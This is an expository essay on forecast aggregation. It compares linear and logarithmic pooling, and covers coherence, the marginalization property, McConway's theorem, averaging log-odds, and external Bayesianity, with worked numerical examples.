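# Whether pooling several good forecasters preserves the properties each one has

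## Forecasters, pooling rules and what it means to preserve a property

Opinion pooling, or forecast aggregation, combines several probability forecasts into one. For example, three climate experts on a panel may put the chance of a given rise in temperature at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but the panel has to give its government a single figure (Dietrich and List 2014, *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*). Forecasters can also be models. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, describe a meteorologist whose weather models give a hurricane a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of striking Miami. Engineers face the same problem when they merge the outputs of several neural networks. The oldest method is to average the forecasts, which Dietrich and List trace to a 1961 paper by Stone, and possibly to Laplace.

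A forecaster can be good in several ways. Her probabilities can obey the probability axioms, and she can revise them correctly when evidence arrives. The events she calls 70% likely can happen 70% of the time. Bettors may also have no way to take money from her. When everyone in a group has one of these qualities, their combined forecast will have it too for some qualities but need not for others, and for several the answer depends on the formula used to combine the forecasts.

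### Worlds, events and probability functions

The theory starts from a finite set of possible worlds, each of which fixes the answer to every question the forecasters care about. An event is a set of worlds. In Dietrich and List's climate example, a world is a combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether greenhouse gas concentrations exceed a threshold, whether concentrations above it cause ice-free Arctic summers, and whether Arctic summers are ice-free. Of the eight possible combinations, (yes, yes, no) is contradictory, which leaves seven worlds. The event "Arctic summers are ice-free" is the set of the four worlds whose third answer is yes.

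A probability function P gives every event a number between 0 and 1. The set of all worlds gets 1, and if events A and B have no world in common, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). The probability of an event is therefore the sum of the probabilities of its worlds, so the probabilities of the worlds determine the probabilities of all events. A forecast that covers only a few events is coherent if at least one probability function agrees with all of its numbers.

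A pooling rule is a function that takes one probability function from each forecaster and returns a single probability function. Applied work often uses a narrower definition. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of combined language model forecasts, defines an aggregation rule as a function from several probabilities for one question to one probability for that question. Under such a rule, the forecasters' views on anything else don't affect the result.

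### The linear and logarithmic pools

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average. For every event A,

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where the weights w₁, …, wₙ are fixed, nonnegative and sum to 1. The logarithmic pool, or geometric pool, uses the weighted geometric average instead, and it works on worlds, not events. For every world ω,

P(ω) = c · P₁(ω)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(ω)^wₙ,

where the constant c rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The probability of an event then comes from adding up its worlds.

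Two forecasters, each with weight one half, assign probabilities to three worlds, a, b and c. Both give probability 0.5 to world a, but they split the rest differently between b and c.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Linear pool | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

The linear row is the arithmetic mean of the two forecasts. For the logarithmic row, the geometric mean of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5, and that of 0.4 and 0.1 is √0.04 = 0.2. The three means 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 sum to 0.9, so we divide each by 0.9. This raises the probability of world a above the 0.5 that both forecasters gave it. The geometric mean of two unequal probabilities is always smaller than their arithmetic mean, so b and c lose probability because the forecasters disagree about them, and rescaling adds part of that loss to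 a.

The linear and logarithmic pools differ most in how they treat low probabilities. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a monster under one of three beds. One expert looks under bed 1, finds nothing and reports (0.04%, 49.98%, 49.98%). The other looks under bed 2, finds nothing and reports (49.98%, 0.04%, 49.98%). Anyone who knew what both experts saw would be nearly sure the monster was under bed 3. The linear pool gives bed 3 a probability of 49.98%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 94.6%.

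In the extreme case, this sensitivity gives each forecaster with positive weight a veto. If one of them gives a world probability zero, so does the logarithmic pool. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats this as an advantage when the forecasters are parts of one system and each should be able to rule out an outcome. But if every world gets probability zero from at least one forecaster, the pool is undefined, because all the products are zero and can't be rescaled to sum to 1. Dietrich and List therefore define the logarithmic pool only for forecasters who give every world a positive probability, a restriction the linear pool doesn't need.

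With only two worlds, yes and no, the logarithmic pool simply averages log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For example, reports of 0.3 and 0.8 have odds of 3/7 and 4. The geometric mean of those odds is about 1.31, which corresponds to a probability of 0.57. The linear pool gives 0.55.

### Preservation and convexity

A pooling rule preserves a property if the pooled forecast has the property whenever every member's forecast has it. The definition requires nothing of the pooled forecast when some member's forecast lacks the property. Suppose one forecaster gives rain 0.6 and no rain 0.5, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.5. Neither forecast is coherent, but their average, 0.5 and 0.5, happens to be. This has no bearing on whether averaging preserves coherence. A rule that puts all the weight on one forecaster, called a "dictatorship" in the literature, trivially preserves every property,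 so theorems on pooling often have to exclude dictatorships.

Each probability function can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the worlds. The linear pool of two forecasters lies on the straight segment between their points, and varying the weights moves it along the segment. So the linear pool preserves a property, whatever the weights, exactly when the set of points with the property is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its members. The same holds for more than two forecasters, because one can average the first two, then average the result with the third, and so on, without leaving the set.

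The three-world example includes cases of both kinds. "World a has probability 0.5" picks out a convex set, so the linear pool preserves it. "Worlds b and c are not equally likely" picks out a set that is not convex. Forecaster 1 considers b more likely than c, forecaster 2 considers c more likely than b, and the segment between them crosses the line where the two are equal. With equal weights the pool lands on that line, so it lacks a property that both forecasters have.

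The test is slightly weaker for a single fixed choice of weights than when it must hold whatever the weights. For example, averaging with weights of one half preserves the property of giving every world a rational probability, but averaging with irrational weights does not. Fixing the weights seldom helps preserve the properties that people care about.

Convexity does not determine whether the logarithmic pool preserves a property, because that pool follows a curve as the weights change. In the example, the set of forecasts that give a probability 0.5 is convex, but the logarithmic pool does not preserve that property. The corresponding test is whether the set contains every rescaled geometric average of its members. The property "world b is at least as likely as world c" passes both tests, since the ratio of b to c in the logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average of the members' ratios.

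### Coherence passes the test

The linear pool preserves coherence, which is the simplest property to check. If A and B have no world in common, each member's probability for "A or B" is the sum of her probabilities for A and for B. A weighted average of sums is the sum of the weighted averages, so the pool's probabilities add in the same way. The pool also gives the set of all worlds probability 1, because each member does and the weights sum to 1.

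Averaging also preserves coherence when the forecasters give numbers for only a few events. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, use the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's characterization of coherence. Each possible world corresponds to a list of truth values, with 1 for each event that happens in it and 0 for each that does not, and a forecast is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of such lists. Suppose event E cannot happen without event F. The possible lists for (E, F) are then (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The forecast (0.6, 0.9) is coherent because it puts weight 0.6 on the first list, 0.3 on the second and 0.1 on the third. The forecast (0.95, 0.55) makes E more likely than F, which E requires, and no weights produce it. Since coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of a fixed set of lists, they form a convex set,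 so any average of them is also coherent.

The logarithmic pool preserves coherence only because its last step rescales the pooled probabilities to sum to 1. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) gives an example in which three epidemiologists assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 to the eradication of polio by 2030. The geometric mean of these is about 0.438. Their probabilities that polio will not be eradicated by then are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, with a geometric mean of about 0.458. The two means sum to about 0.896, so they are incoherent until rescaled.

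None of this covers forecasters who are incoherent to begin with. One can make each forecast coherent and then pool them, or pool them first and then make the result coherent. Pettigrew (2017) shows in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* that the two orders can give different answers.

### Properties that one probability function cannot have

Coherence and judgments about which events are likely or independent are properties of a single probability function. One such function is not enough to assess a forecaster's other good properties.

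A forecaster is Bayesian if, on learning that event E has happened, she replaces her probability for X with her old probability for "X and E" divided by her old probability for E. Pooling preserves this property if the pool of the forecasters' probabilities after the evidence follows from the pool of their probabilities before it by the same formula.

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases to which she gives probability p, the event happens in a fraction p. Calibration is a property of a record of forecasts and outcomes, or of a probability model of that record, so a single forecast of 0.7 is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated. A calibrated forecaster may know very little. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day is calibrated if it rains on half of all days. When calibrated forecasters' forecasts differ, their average tends not to be calibrated.

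A forecaster may also resist betting opponents, meaning that no package of bets at her prices loses money whatever happens. Treat her probability for an event as the price at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. The forecaster at (0.95, 0.55) buys a ticket on E for 0.95 and sells one on F for 0.55. If E happens, F happens too, so the payouts cancel and she loses 0.40. She also loses 0.40 if neither happens, and she loses 1.40 if only F happens. A coherent forecaster can't be caught this way, because every ticket at her price has an expected gain of zero by her own probabilities, and a package that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain. For a single round of betting, resistance is therefore equivalent to coherence, and the linear pool preserves it. When betting continues indefinitely and prices change, an average of two unexploitable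 reasoners (the "logical inductors") can be exploitable.

We can still ask whether the set is convex in each of these cases, but we would be averaging entire plans for responding to evidence, records of forecasts or histories of prices, rather than single forecasts. A set of such objects can fail to be convex even when every individual forecast in them is coherent.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

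Comparing a pooled forecast with its members requires a measure of error. For a yes-or-no event with forecast p, the Brier score is (p − x)², averaged over cases, where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a forecast over several worlds, the squares are summed over the worlds, with x equal to 1 for the actual world. The logarithmic score is −ln p, where p is the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better for both scores as written here, but many authors flip the sign and treat scores as rewards. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes both conventions. It also reports that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and that Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the logarithmic score.

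Both scores are strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines this to mean that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting her actual probability. In an example from Predd and colleagues, someone who believes 0.6 expects a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65. If absolute error replaces squared error, she has an incentive to exaggerate, because her expected score is 0.48 if she reports 0.6 and 0.47 if she reports 0.65.

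The two scores differ most near 0 and 1. If an event happens, lowering its forecast from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998, but raises the logarithmic score from 4.6 to 6.9. A forecast of 0 would make the logarithmic score infinite.

In the three-world example, if a is the actual world, the logarithmic pool has a better Brier score than the linear pool (0.296 to 0.375). If b or c is actual, the linear pool has the better score (0.875 to 0.963). Predd and colleagues proved that, under any proper score, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better in every possible world, and that no coherent forecast is beaten in this way. Both pools are coherent, so neither can beat the other in every world, and coherence alone gives no reason to prefer one of them.

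Each score has a pool that fits it. Neyman and Roughgarden consider how a forecaster's score would differ between any two possible worlds, and choose the pooled forecast whose differences are the weighted averages of the members' differences. Under the Brier score, these differences are proportional to differences in probability, and the method yields the linear pool. Under the logarithmic score, they are differences in the logarithms of the probabilities, and it yields the logarithmic pool.

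### A fair compromise or an accurate forecast

Whether losing a property is a defect depends on what the pooled forecast is for. Dietrich and List distinguish procedural aims from epistemic ones. On the procedural view, the pool should represent the members' opinions fairly, which may require equal weights even when some members know more than others. On the epistemic view, it should reflect the evidence and track the truth, and more competent members should count for more. Elkin and Pettigrew list uses of both sorts: summarizing a scientific community's views for a policymaker, acting on behalf of a group, or revising one's own opinion in light of other people's. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg address the last use when they ask how to benefit from evidence that others gathered but reported only as a conclusion.

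Suppose every expert on the climate panel gives some event probability 0.9. If the pooled probability is meant to be a compromise, it should also be 0.9, since any other figure would misrepresent them all. But if the aim is accuracy, and each expert reached 0.9 from a much lower starting point using separate evidence, the pooled probability should be above 0.9, because the combined evidence supports a higher figure. For that situation, Dietrich and List recommend the multiplicative pool, which multiplies the experts' probabilities instead of averaging them.

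They also hold that linear pooling has a procedural justification but no epistemic one, which is too strong as a general claim. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes a situation in which averaging gives exactly the right probability. Only one of several cases applies, nobody knows which, and each report is the probability of the event in one of the cases. The weights are then the probabilities of the cases, and the linear pool computes the overall probability from the conditional ones. An aggregator should therefore average two weather models if they think that one is right and cannot tell which, but not if they think that each is right given its own information and lacks some information the other has.

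## Pooling each event on its own: the marginalization property

An aggregator can ask the same forecasters a question in more or less detail. A weather service that wants the probability of a dry day can ask about "dry" and "wet", or it can ask about "dry", "rain" and "snow" and add the last two after pooling. The marginalization property requires the pooled probability of a dry day to be the same either way. In general, merging some worlds in every member's forecast and then pooling must give the same result as pooling the detailed forecasts and then merging those worlds.

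The linear pool has this property because adding probabilities and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging first. The logarithmic pool lacks it. In the three-world example, the pool gave world *a* a probability of 0.556, although both forecasters gave it 0.5. If we merge *b* and *c* before pooling, each forecaster reports 0.5 for *a* and 0.5 for "*b* or *c*", and the pool gives world *a* a probability of 0.5.

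The gap comes entirely from the disagreement about b and c. Given that a is false, forecaster 1 puts 0.8 on b and 0.2 on c, and forecaster 2 does the reverse. The geometric mean is 0.4 for both b and c, so the two means sum to 0.8. The odds on a in the merged pool are 1, and dividing them by 0.8 gives odds of 1.25, or a probability of 0.556. The same calculation works for any world and any forecasters. The sum is 1 when all the forecasters divide the remaining probability in the same proportions, and less than 1 otherwise. Disagreement about the alternatives to a world therefore always raises that world's probability in the logarithmic pool.

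### An equivalent condition

A pooling rule has eventwise independence if the pooled probability of an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. Formally, for each event A there is a function D_A such that

P(A) = D_A(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)).

The marginalization property allows a different pooling function for each event. The logarithmic pool lacks this property. If two forecasters both assign probability 0.5 to world a, the pooled probability can be 0.5 or 0.556, depending on the probabilities they assign to b and c.

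The statistician Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that eventwise independence and the marginalization property are equivalent. His result applies to rules that can pool forecasts on any list of events closed under "and", "or" and "not", including shorter lists drawn from a longer one. If a rule has eventwise independence, the pooled probability of an event A depends only on the members' probabilities for A. Shortening the list doesn't change those probabilities, so the pooled probability stays the same too.

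For the converse, take the shortest list that contains A, which consists of A, not-A, the certain event and the impossible event. A member's probability for A determines her probabilities for everything else on this list, so the pooled probability of A can depend only on the members' probabilities for A. By the marginalization property, pooling on the long list gives A the same probability, so the result there also depends only on the members' probabilities for A.

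### Why only weighted averages qualify

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) showed that eventwise independence leaves very little freedom in choosing a pooling rule, even though it lets each event have its own function. In Dietrich and List's version of the theorem, if there are more than two worlds, the linear pools are the only eventwise independent rules that accept every possible combination of forecasts and preserve unanimity. Preserving unanimity means that if all members submit the same probability function, the pool is that function.

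Three worlds, a, b and c, are enough to show why the events must share one pooling function. Suppose everyone submits the same forecast and it gives b probability 0. By unanimity, the pooled probability of b is also 0, so D_b(0, …, 0) = 0. Now suppose the members give a any probabilities they like, give b probability 0, and put the rest on c. Each member's probability for "a or b" equals her probability for a, and the pooled probabilities of the two events are also equal because b adds 0. The functions for "a or b" and for a therefore agree on every set of reports. Swapping a and b shows that the function for "a or b" also agrees with the one for b, so a and b have the same function. The same reasoning extends to the other events, so a single function D applies to all of them.

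Next, let member i give a probability xᵢ and b probability yᵢ, with the rest on c. Her probability for "a or b" is xᵢ + yᵢ. The pool has to obey the addition rule too, so

D(x₁ + y₁, …, xₙ + yₙ) = D(x₁, …, xₙ) + D(y₁, …, yₙ).

If every forecaster but one reports 0, doubling or halving that forecaster's report must double or halve the pooled probability D. D also stays between 0 and 1, so it can't jump erratically between such points. Only D(x₁, …, xₙ) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ meets these conditions. The weight wᵢ is the pooled probability of an event to which forecaster i gives 1 and everyone else gives 0, so it can't be negative. The weights sum to 1 because the certain event has probability 1. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) proves the corresponding result for continuous quantities in a similar way.

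The argument needs a third world to hold the remaining probability. With only "yes" and "no", the addition rule requires only that the two pooled probabilities sum to 1, and many pooling rules satisfy this, including the median of an odd number of forecasts. With three worlds, the median can fail. If three forecasters report (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), the median for every world is 0.25, so the medians sum to 0.75 instead of 1.

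The theorem also rules out weights that vary by event. Dietrich and List point out that such weights are tempting because a person may judge some events better than others. Suppose that in the three-world example, forecaster 1 is the expert on b, forecaster 2 is the expert on c, and each gets full weight on that world. Then b gets 0.4, c gets 0.4, and a still gets 0.5, so the probabilities sum to 1.3 instead of 1.

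Dropping the unanimity requirement adds little flexibility. For continuous quantities, Koliander and colleagues prove that eventwise independence alone permits only one addition to the linear pool, a fixed distribution with a fixed weight, neither of which depends on the forecasts. With three worlds, for example, a rule could put weight 0.1 on the uniform distribution and 0.9 on the forecasters' average. If two forecasters each gave world a a probability of 0.5, the pooled probability would be 0.483. If the fixed distribution has all the weight, the rule ignores the forecasters.

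### The case for the property

A rule without the marginalization property lets whoever draws up the list of events influence the result. In the three-world example, a chair who wants a high probability for a can have the panel distinguish b from c, which raises the logarithmic pool's probability for a from 0.5 to 0.556. If the forecasters disagree more sharply, splitting their remaining half 0.49 to 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.49, a rises to 0.78. A chair who wants a low probability can instead divide a into two cases about which the forecasters disagree. If they split their 0.5 for a in the proportions they used for b and c in the original example, a falls to 0.444. Dietrich and List call this agenda manipulation, and eventwise independence makes it impossible. They also note that eventwise independence lets a panel divide the work and pool its opinions on one event at a time.

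Elkin and Pettigrew also appeal to intuition. They argue that a group's probability that a coin will land heads shouldn't depend on its members' opinions about whether the average global temperature will reach a new record. This is plausible, but it is no reason to prefer the linear pool to the logarithmic one. Koliander and colleagues note that the logarithmic pool keeps two matters separate when every forecaster treats them as independent. So if every member treats the coin and the temperature as independent, the logarithmic pool's probability for heads depends only on the members' probabilities for heads.

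### The case against it

Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, argue that the property wastes evidence. In their example, Mr. X asks two political scientists he doesn't know whether former US president Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. Suspecting that many professors are eccentric, he also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The first gives that a probability of 0 and gives New Jersey 0.85. The second is certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial and gives New Jersey 0.9.

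Someone who saw only the answers about residence might reasonably weight the professors equally and arrive at 0.875. Mr. X has also seen the other answers, so he should give the second professor no weight, which leaves 0.85, though Kyburg and Pittarelli allow that people who believe in extraterrestrials on Earth might keep close track of the celebrities they suspect. A linear pool can't make this adjustment because its weights are fixed. Mr. X can still screen his experts with the extraterrestrial question and then average the forecasts of those who pass. The whole procedure then violates eventwise independence, since the answers about extraterrestrials affect the result about residence, but that doesn't seem to be a problem for him.

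However, the example does not favor the logarithmic pool, which is undefined here because each professor gives probability 0 to every world the other considers possible. Even where it is defined, it uses the wider opinions only to raise the probability of worlds whose alternatives are in dispute, and this adjustment does not depend on who is reliable.

Another objection concerns composite events. Dietrich and List see no reason why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the forecasters' probabilities for that combination, when the forecasters also have opinions about snow and about wind. Suppose one forecaster gives snow 0.5 and rules out wind, while another gives wind 0.5 and rules out snow. Both give "snow or wind" 0.5, though for incompatible reasons, so a rule that satisfies eventwise independence and preserves unanimity must do the same. But if each forecaster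 understands only the hazard she considers possible, and the two hazards are unrelated, the probability of at least one occurring is 0.75.

Dietrich and List (2013), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, propose requiring independence only for basic events, which they call premises. A group would pool its probabilities for "rain" and for "heat", estimate how strongly the two are correlated, and derive the probability of "rain and heat" from these figures. This answers the objection, but the group may still have to average. When the premises have certain logical connections, independence on the premises and a unanimity condition together force the group to average, with the same weights for every premise. The first part of *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* gives a weaker result for a wider class of event lists, where the same function must be used to pool every event but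 need not be an average. Dietrich and List also concede that no purely formal test separates basic events from composite ones. Someone has to choose which events count as basic, and that choice can affect the outcome.

A broader reply is that a pool does not need this kind of consistency. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) attributes this view to Lindley and to Genest and Zidek, who argued that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and so need not behave as one person's probabilities would. That is a fair answer to anyone who defends marginalization as a requirement of rationality, but it does not solve the practical problem that a panel's chair can change the result by redrawing the list of events.

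### Probabilities or log-odds

Forecasting websites often ask separate yes-or-no questions, and their users disagree about whether to average the probabilities or the log-odds. Mennen (2021), in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, objects that log-odds averages on related questions don't add up. Suppose exactly one of three events A, B and C will happen, and three experts give the same forecasts as in the median example above: 50% for one event and 25% for each of the others, with a different favorite each time. For A the odds are 1, 1/3 and 1/3. Their geometric mean is about 0.48, which corresponds to a probability of 32.5%. B and C also get 32.5%, so the total is 97.4%. Averaging the probabilities gives each event one third.

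Averaging log-odds one question at a time satisfies eventwise independence but can give incoherent results. The logarithmic pool instead works on all three events together, and also gives one third to each. Its results are coherent, but it doesn't satisfy eventwise independence. By the theorem, only a linear pool can be coherent, satisfy eventwise independence and preserve unanimity.

One commenter replied that an aggregator can rescale the three results to sum to 1. Mennen answered that the probability of A would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C, and that asking about them could only raise it. A rational forecaster's current probability is the average of those she expects to hold after learning more, so an aggregator who knows in advance that a further question can only raise a probability should have raised it already.

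Supporters of averaging log-odds cite reports from commenters on Mennen's post that log-odds averages and medians consistently beat averages of probabilities on single yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They also object that averaging probabilities nearly ignores extreme forecasts. The average of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, and so is the average of 10% and one in a trillion. Mennen replies that an extreme probability need not reflect strong evidence. Someone who thinks a coin is fair gives any particular sequence of 20 flips a probability of about one in a million, and giving one sequence 10% would be a more remarkable claim. Log-odds also have no upper or lower limit, so a single unreliable forecaster can move the log-odds average as far as she likes.

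Two examples from the comments show that the reported probabilities alone don't determine how best to pool them. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. Averaging the probabilities gives about 1 in 100, which would make the tickets look like a bargain, while averaging log-odds gives about 1 in 20 million. In the second, a reply to the first, ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine know only that the sequence is long and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. The reports are the same as in the lottery example, but here the aggregator should favor the tenth person's estimate.

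Another commenter built a model that favors averaging log-odds. The probability of an event drifts over time, and each expert sees it at a random moment that she can't identify. Experts who looked later know more, and their forecasts tend to be more extreme. Averaging log-odds gives extreme forecasts more influence, so it also favors the better-informed experts. In simulations, it beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and Mennen accepted that it did so for good reasons. This result is compatible with the objection about additivity, which applies only when questions are logically linked. The model concerns a single yes-or-no question, where log-odds averages are always coherent.

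Tammet and colleagues prove that with two equally weighted reports, averaging the probabilities and averaging the log-odds (the geometric pool) always give results on the same side of one half. The choice of method therefore doesn't affect decisions that depend only on whether the event is more likely than not. This does not extend to three reports. Forecasts of 2%, 80% and 80% give 54% by averaging probabilities but 41% by averaging log-odds. Even with two reports, the choice can matter when the stakes are uneven. Reports of 1% and 10% give 5.5% by the first method and 3.2% by the second, so a ticket that costs 4 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens is worth buying only under the first.

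### Sevilla's aggregation paradox

Sevilla (2021), in *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, offers a different diagnosis of Mennen's example. Suppose the outcomes A, B and C have prior probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and some evidence has probability e₁, e₂ and e₃ under each of them. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching e and rescales. If we care only about A and not-A, we need the probability of the evidence given not-A, which is

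(p₂e₂ + p₃e₃) / (p₂ + p₃).

How strongly the evidence supports A over not-A depends on the priors of B and C. People who agree on how likely the evidence is under each of the three outcomes can therefore disagree about how strongly it supports A over not-A.

In a commenter's example, a coin is fair, two-headed or two-tailed, and two people who each give "fair" a probability of 1/2 see it land heads. The person who gave the other 1/2 to "two-headed" lowers her probability for "fair" to 1/3, while the person who gave it to "two-tailed" raises hers to 1.

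Sevilla concludes that the mistake in Mennen's example is reducing each expert's forecast to odds on A against not-A before pooling. Sevilla had made a similar mistake in work on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. Merging outcomes before combining the updates gave poor results, and merging them afterward improved performance.

In the comments, Mennen attributes the discrepancy to the experts' different beliefs about what happens if A is false. The formula for the logarithmic pool supports this. In his example, the geometric means of the experts' probabilities for B and C, given not-A, sum to 0.96, and dividing the odds on A by that sum raises A's probability from 32.5% to exactly one third. Mennen also considered whether averaging log-odds tacitly assumes that all outcomes start out equally likely. A would then have a prior of 1/2 in the yes-or-no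 version and 1/3 in the three-way version, which could explain the different answers. He rejected this explanation because it fails for continuous quantities. Relabeling a quantity, for example by measuring a cube's volume instead of its side, turns a uniform prior into a non-uniform one, yet the logarithmic pool gives matching answers on both scales.

The paradox is sound as a point about evidence, but the experts in Mennen's example report probabilities, and the only correct way to summarize these is to add the probabilities of B and C to get the probability of not-A. Sevilla's argument does support the practical rule that anyone using the logarithmic pool should combine the forecasts in full detail before merging outcomes. Sevilla doesn't say how much detail is enough. One can always divide an outcome further, and the logarithmic pool changes its answer whenever the forecasters disagree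 about the new division.

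## Updating before or after pooling: external Bayesianity and its conflict with marginalization

Suppose the two forecasters in the three-world example learn that world c is false. Forecaster 1 started with (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and now gives a 0.556 and b 0.444. Forecaster 2 started with (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and now gives a 0.833 and b 0.167. They can pool these new forecasts, or they can pool the old ones and update the result. The pooled probability of a, with equal weights, is then:

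| | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.694 | 0.667 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.714 | 0.714 |

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if updating every forecast on shared evidence and then pooling always gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Madansky introduced the property in a 1964 report for the RAND Corporation. To an outsider who sees only the pooled forecasts, a group using such a rule responds to shared evidence as a single Bayesian would.

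Evidence seldom rules a world out completely, so the exact definition uses a likelihood function L. For each world ω, L(ω) is a positive number, the probability of the evidence if ω is the actual world. In an example from Dietrich and List, a climate panel learns that a revolutionary carbon-capture technology is in use. This is more likely in worlds with low greenhouse gas concentrations, so L is higher there. A forecaster with probability function P who learns the evidence moves to

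P^L(ω) = P(ω)L(ω) / Σ P(ω′)L(ω′),

where the sum runs over all worlds ω′. Learning that an event has happened is the limiting case in which L is 1 inside the event and 0 outside it. A pooling rule F is externally Bayesian if, for all forecasts and every L,

F(P₁^L, …, Pₙ^L) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)^L.

The same L appears throughout, so the members must all receive the evidence and agree on how likely it was in each world, though they may disagree about everything else.

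### Why the logarithmic pool has the property

Updating multiplies each member's probability for ω by L(ω) and then by a constant that is the same for every world. The logarithmic pool raises these products to the powers w₁, …, wₙ and multiplies them together. Apart from constants, the result is

P₁(ω)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(ω)^wₙ · L(ω)^(w₁ + … + wₙ).

The weights sum to 1, so the last factor is L(ω). Pooling first and updating afterward gives the same expression up to constants, which rescaling removes.

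If the weights summed to 2, a group that updated before pooling would count the evidence twice. Let a, b and c be a dry day, rain and snow, and suppose the radio forecasts a wet day, which it does with probability 0.8 before wet days and 0.4 before dry ones. With weights that sum to 1, the logarithmic pool gives a dry day a probability of 0.385 in either order. With a weight of 1 for each forecaster, it gives 0.61 if the group pools first and 0.44 if it updates first. The order doesn't matter when the evidence only rules out a world, because the likelihoods are then all 0 or 1, and squaring doesn't change them. After learning that c is false, the group with weights of 1 gets 0.862 in either order.

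Evidence can also come as a direct change in probabilities, as when a glimpse of the sky makes a dry day more likely without settling the matter. Updating on such evidence is called Jeffrey conditioning, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, showed that a pooling rule is externally Bayesian exactly when it gives the same result whether this updating comes before or after pooling, provided that the evidence is described by how much it changes the odds and not by the resulting probabilities. In the three-world example, suppose the glimpse multiplies everyone's odds on a by four. Both forecasters move from 0.5 to 0.8, and the logarithmic pool of their new forecasts puts a at 0.833. Pooling first gives odds of 1.25, which the update raises to 5, or 0.833 again. But if the instruction is "set your probability for a to 0.8", pooling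 first gives 0.8 and pooling last gives 0.833.

### What a group risks without it

Dietrich and List defend the property on the grounds that, if the order of updating and pooling matters, someone who holds information can manipulate the result by choosing when to release it. A chair who uses the linear pool and wants a high probability for a would announce that c is false before the panel pools its forecasts, since this gives 0.694, while announcing it afterward gives 0.667.

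A group that trades at its pooled probabilities can also lose money for certain. Dietrich (2019), in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, credits this argument to Russell and colleagues' 2015 paper *Groupthink*. In the three-world example, suppose everyone will soon learn whether c is true, and the group buys and sells tickets at the linear pool's prices. A bettor buys a ticket worth $100 if a is true for $50, and a ticket worth $69.44 if c is true for $17.36, spending $67.36 in total. If c turns out to be true, she collects $69.44 on the second ticket. If c is false, the members update and pool again, the price of a rises to 0.694, and she sells the first ticket back to the group for $69.44. The group loses $2.08 either way.

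Every price the group posted was coherent. The group lost because of how its prices changed, and the earlier result that coherence protects a forecaster applies only to a single round of betting.

### Whether other rules qualify

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule. Koliander and colleagues state the main condition, called the likelihood principle. Before rescaling, the pooled probability of a world may depend only on the members' probabilities for that world, through the same function for every world.

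Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described all the externally Bayesian rules and weakened the conditions that single out the logarithmic pool. As Koliander and colleagues report the result for continuous quantities, the function may differ from world to world and the conditions still single out the logarithmic pool, provided the rule also preserves unanimity. Without unanimity, the rule can multiply the logarithmic pool by a fixed factor for each world, which might represent the aggregator's own opinion. With a finite set of worlds, the conditions also allow some negative weights, as the short proof above shows, since it requires only that the weights sum to 1. Weights of 2 and −1 would satisfy the conditions, although the pool would then lower its probability for a world whenever the second forecaster raised hers.

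These theorems depend on the likelihood principle. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, write that external Bayesianity and unanimity are enough to give the logarithmic pool. Dietrich and List point out, however, that the weights may then depend on the forecasts. The weights need only stay the same when shared evidence arrives.

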